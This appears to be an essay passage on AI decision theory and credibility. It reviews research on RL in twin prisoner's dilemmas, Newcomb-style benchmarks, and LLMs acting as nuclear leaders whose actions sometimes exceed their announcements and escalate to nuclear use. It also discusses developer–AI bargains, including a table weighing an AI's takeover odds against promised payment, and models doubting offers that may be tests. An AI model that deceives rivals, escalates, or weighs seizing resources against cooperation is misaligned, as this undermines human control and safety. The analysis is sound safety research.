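The evidence comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a short research note. RL is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more common. In a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the model plays against a copy of itself. After training on such games, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 favoured CDT more, even in its answers to abstract questions.

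Racing scores more than stopping whatever the twin does, so if training compares attempts against the same move by the twin, it teaches both copies to race.

The shift in Kimi's abstract views is more surprising. The model may have learned a general way of reasoning. Alternatively, its earlier training data may have included many texts that link CDT with racing in this game, and training it to race may have strengthened that link. The note is an initial demonstration on a single model, and it doesn't show that Kimi became less likely to keep a promise. But it suggests that a developer could unintentionally change a model's decision theory by training it on competitive tasks.

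### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Researchers have mostly tested models' decision theory by asking them questions. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, where someone else's decision depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or on similar reasoning. According to a summary by the software company PromptLayer, models that solved these problems better were also more likely to favour evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full.

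A larger set, DTBench, has since become available. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes it as 537 questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. The set has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box.

Later results also lean towards EDT, though the evidence is thin. The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports the finding in its title, but also describes pilot results in which models were less likely to cooperate in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The two problems are structured similarly, so a model with a settled decision theory should usually treat them alike. In a University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and only 48.7% on questions about CDT. Some models may therefore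 favour one-boxing partly because they are bad at working out what CDT recommends.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can also lead models to cooperate. One measure of similarity it uses is how often two agents give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Random guessers would agree about 34% of the time. Rival states whose AIs had learned from much the same texts might benefit from this tendency to cooperate, but it would also give a state a reason to build an AI that imitated the rival AI's answers and then cheated.

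None of these tests shows whether a model would follow through. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but doesn't pay the driver in the hitchhiker story. Once it is in the city, it already knows that the driver rescued it, so paying would be evidence only that it had lost $1,000. For the same reason, it wouldn't retaliate after an attack. A model could therefore give the cooperative answer to every question about Newcomb's problem and still break its promises. What a model recommends in a questionnaire can also differ from what it does when it has something to gain.

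### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of nuclear-armed states in two-player games. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne also gave each option a score and counted an action as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

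| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was more aggressive | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was milder | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but only 27% of the time at middle levels, a drop that its average doesn't show. At middle levels, Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. If a real agent behaved like this, a rival that tested it on small promises would learn little about whether it would keep large ones.

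GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. A race to AGI might look to an AI very much like a game with a deadline.

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Only 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn.

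Credibility didn't guarantee peace. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome depended on what each side expected the other to do, and Claude's copies believed each other's threats.

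### Objections to the simulations

Payne's announcements were not promises in the usual sense, because nobody had given the model anything in exchange for them. In the paper's detailed account of a turn, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so an announcement could affect the opponent only on later turns. Another passage, however, describes announcements as a way to communicate within the turn. The match rates measure how often models did what they had announced, but not whether they would honour a bargain.

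The rules also rewarded aggression. On each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung of the ladder gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually lose ground and get nothing for having kept the peace. Some scenarios also encouraged aggression, including one in which players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. It isn't very surprising that models playing to win under these rules never gave way.

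Another complaint concerns accidents. If a model chose an action involving nuclear weapons, even as a signal, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents never made an action milder, and that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne acknowledges the second point. In both wars, the accident escalated a choice by GPT-5.2. In one of them, GPT-5.2 announced 725 points and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne's summary lists the two numbers as its announcement and its action, as if GPT-5.2 had deceived its opponent.

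Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that such games reveal how models behave but little about how people would. They attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Strategists such as Schelling and Kahn wrote at length about threats and resolve, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts might take threats more literally than the people who made them.

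In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from the games themselves. In their own crisis game, AI players found ways to avoid war even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. The players began using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They also described their moves freely, while the players in Payne's game chose from a menu. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running a single model a few hundred times while varying one factor at a time.

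If they are right, the designer's choice of objective may matter more than the model's general character. A state that tells its AI to win the race might get an agent that breaks promises, even if the same model would keep them under a different instruction.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions on every point and that newer models, which have since overtaken all three he tested, may behave differently. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he adds that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear weapons, but that deception and changing attitudes to risk would matter wherever the stakes are high. That seems a fair reading. The simulations are poor evidence about how often an AI would start a war, and somewhat better evidence that a model's reliability in calm conditions may not last under pressure.

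### Deals between people and AI systems

If designers can't reliably build the dispositions they want, they might bargain with the AI systems they have. An AI whose goals conflicted with its developer's might admit the conflict, or help with safety research, in return for something it wanted. *Precommitments* suggests there may be a period when neither people nor AIs are fully in control and AIs could offer guarantees about future safety in exchange for credible promises from humanity.

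Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory of war to such bargains and finds the same commitment problem. If AI systems keep getting more capable, a deal that suits both sides today may not suit the AIs tomorrow, so people have little reason to trust that it will last. Goldstein proposes limiting increases in AI capabilities and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. The limits would be hard to carry out during a race, because a developer that limited its own AI would fall behind.

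While people still have more power than the AI, the AI has more reason to worry about being cheated. The developer could accept its help and then refuse to pay, or retrain it so it no longer wanted the payment. Schelling's point about the right to be sued applies here, because an AI can't take its developer to court.

How much an AI has to trust people before it cooperates depends on its alternatives. Say a developer promises an AI 20 units of some resource for its cooperation, and the AI could instead try to seize all 100 units, getting nothing if it failed. An AI that cared equally about every unit would cooperate only if the chance of being paid was more than five times its chance of a successful takeover. A risk-averse AI that valued resources at the square root of their quantity would cooperate if the chance of being paid was more than about 2.2 times its chance of a successful takeover.

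| AI's chance of seizing everything | Chance of payment it needs if it values every unit equally | Chance of payment it needs if it is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 25% | More than 11% |
| 15% | More than 75% | More than 34% |
| 30% | No promise of 20 units is enough | More than 67% |

This is one attraction of training AIs to avoid risk, the subject of *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). The table also suggests making deals early, while an AI has little chance of taking over. Unfortunately, developers will see the least need to offer it anything then.

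The way developers test models makes their promises to those models harder to believe. Developers often put a model in an invented situation to see what it will do, and the test works only if the model believes the situation is real. A model that has learned about this practice has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test. A developer could reserve a particular phrase for genuine offers, but the model would still have to trust the developer never to use it in tests.

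Keeping small promises might help. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This costs little and gives later models some evidence of good faith. But a model that learns from public text can also learn that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it could reasonably be unsure which better predicts how the company would treat a promise that is hard to keep.

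A developer could make a larger promise more credible by giving the payment to an independent trustee, who would hold it until the AI had done its part. The developer could not then easily take the money back, though a government might still seize it. The AI would have to believe that the trustee existed, and it might have no way of checking except by asking the developer.
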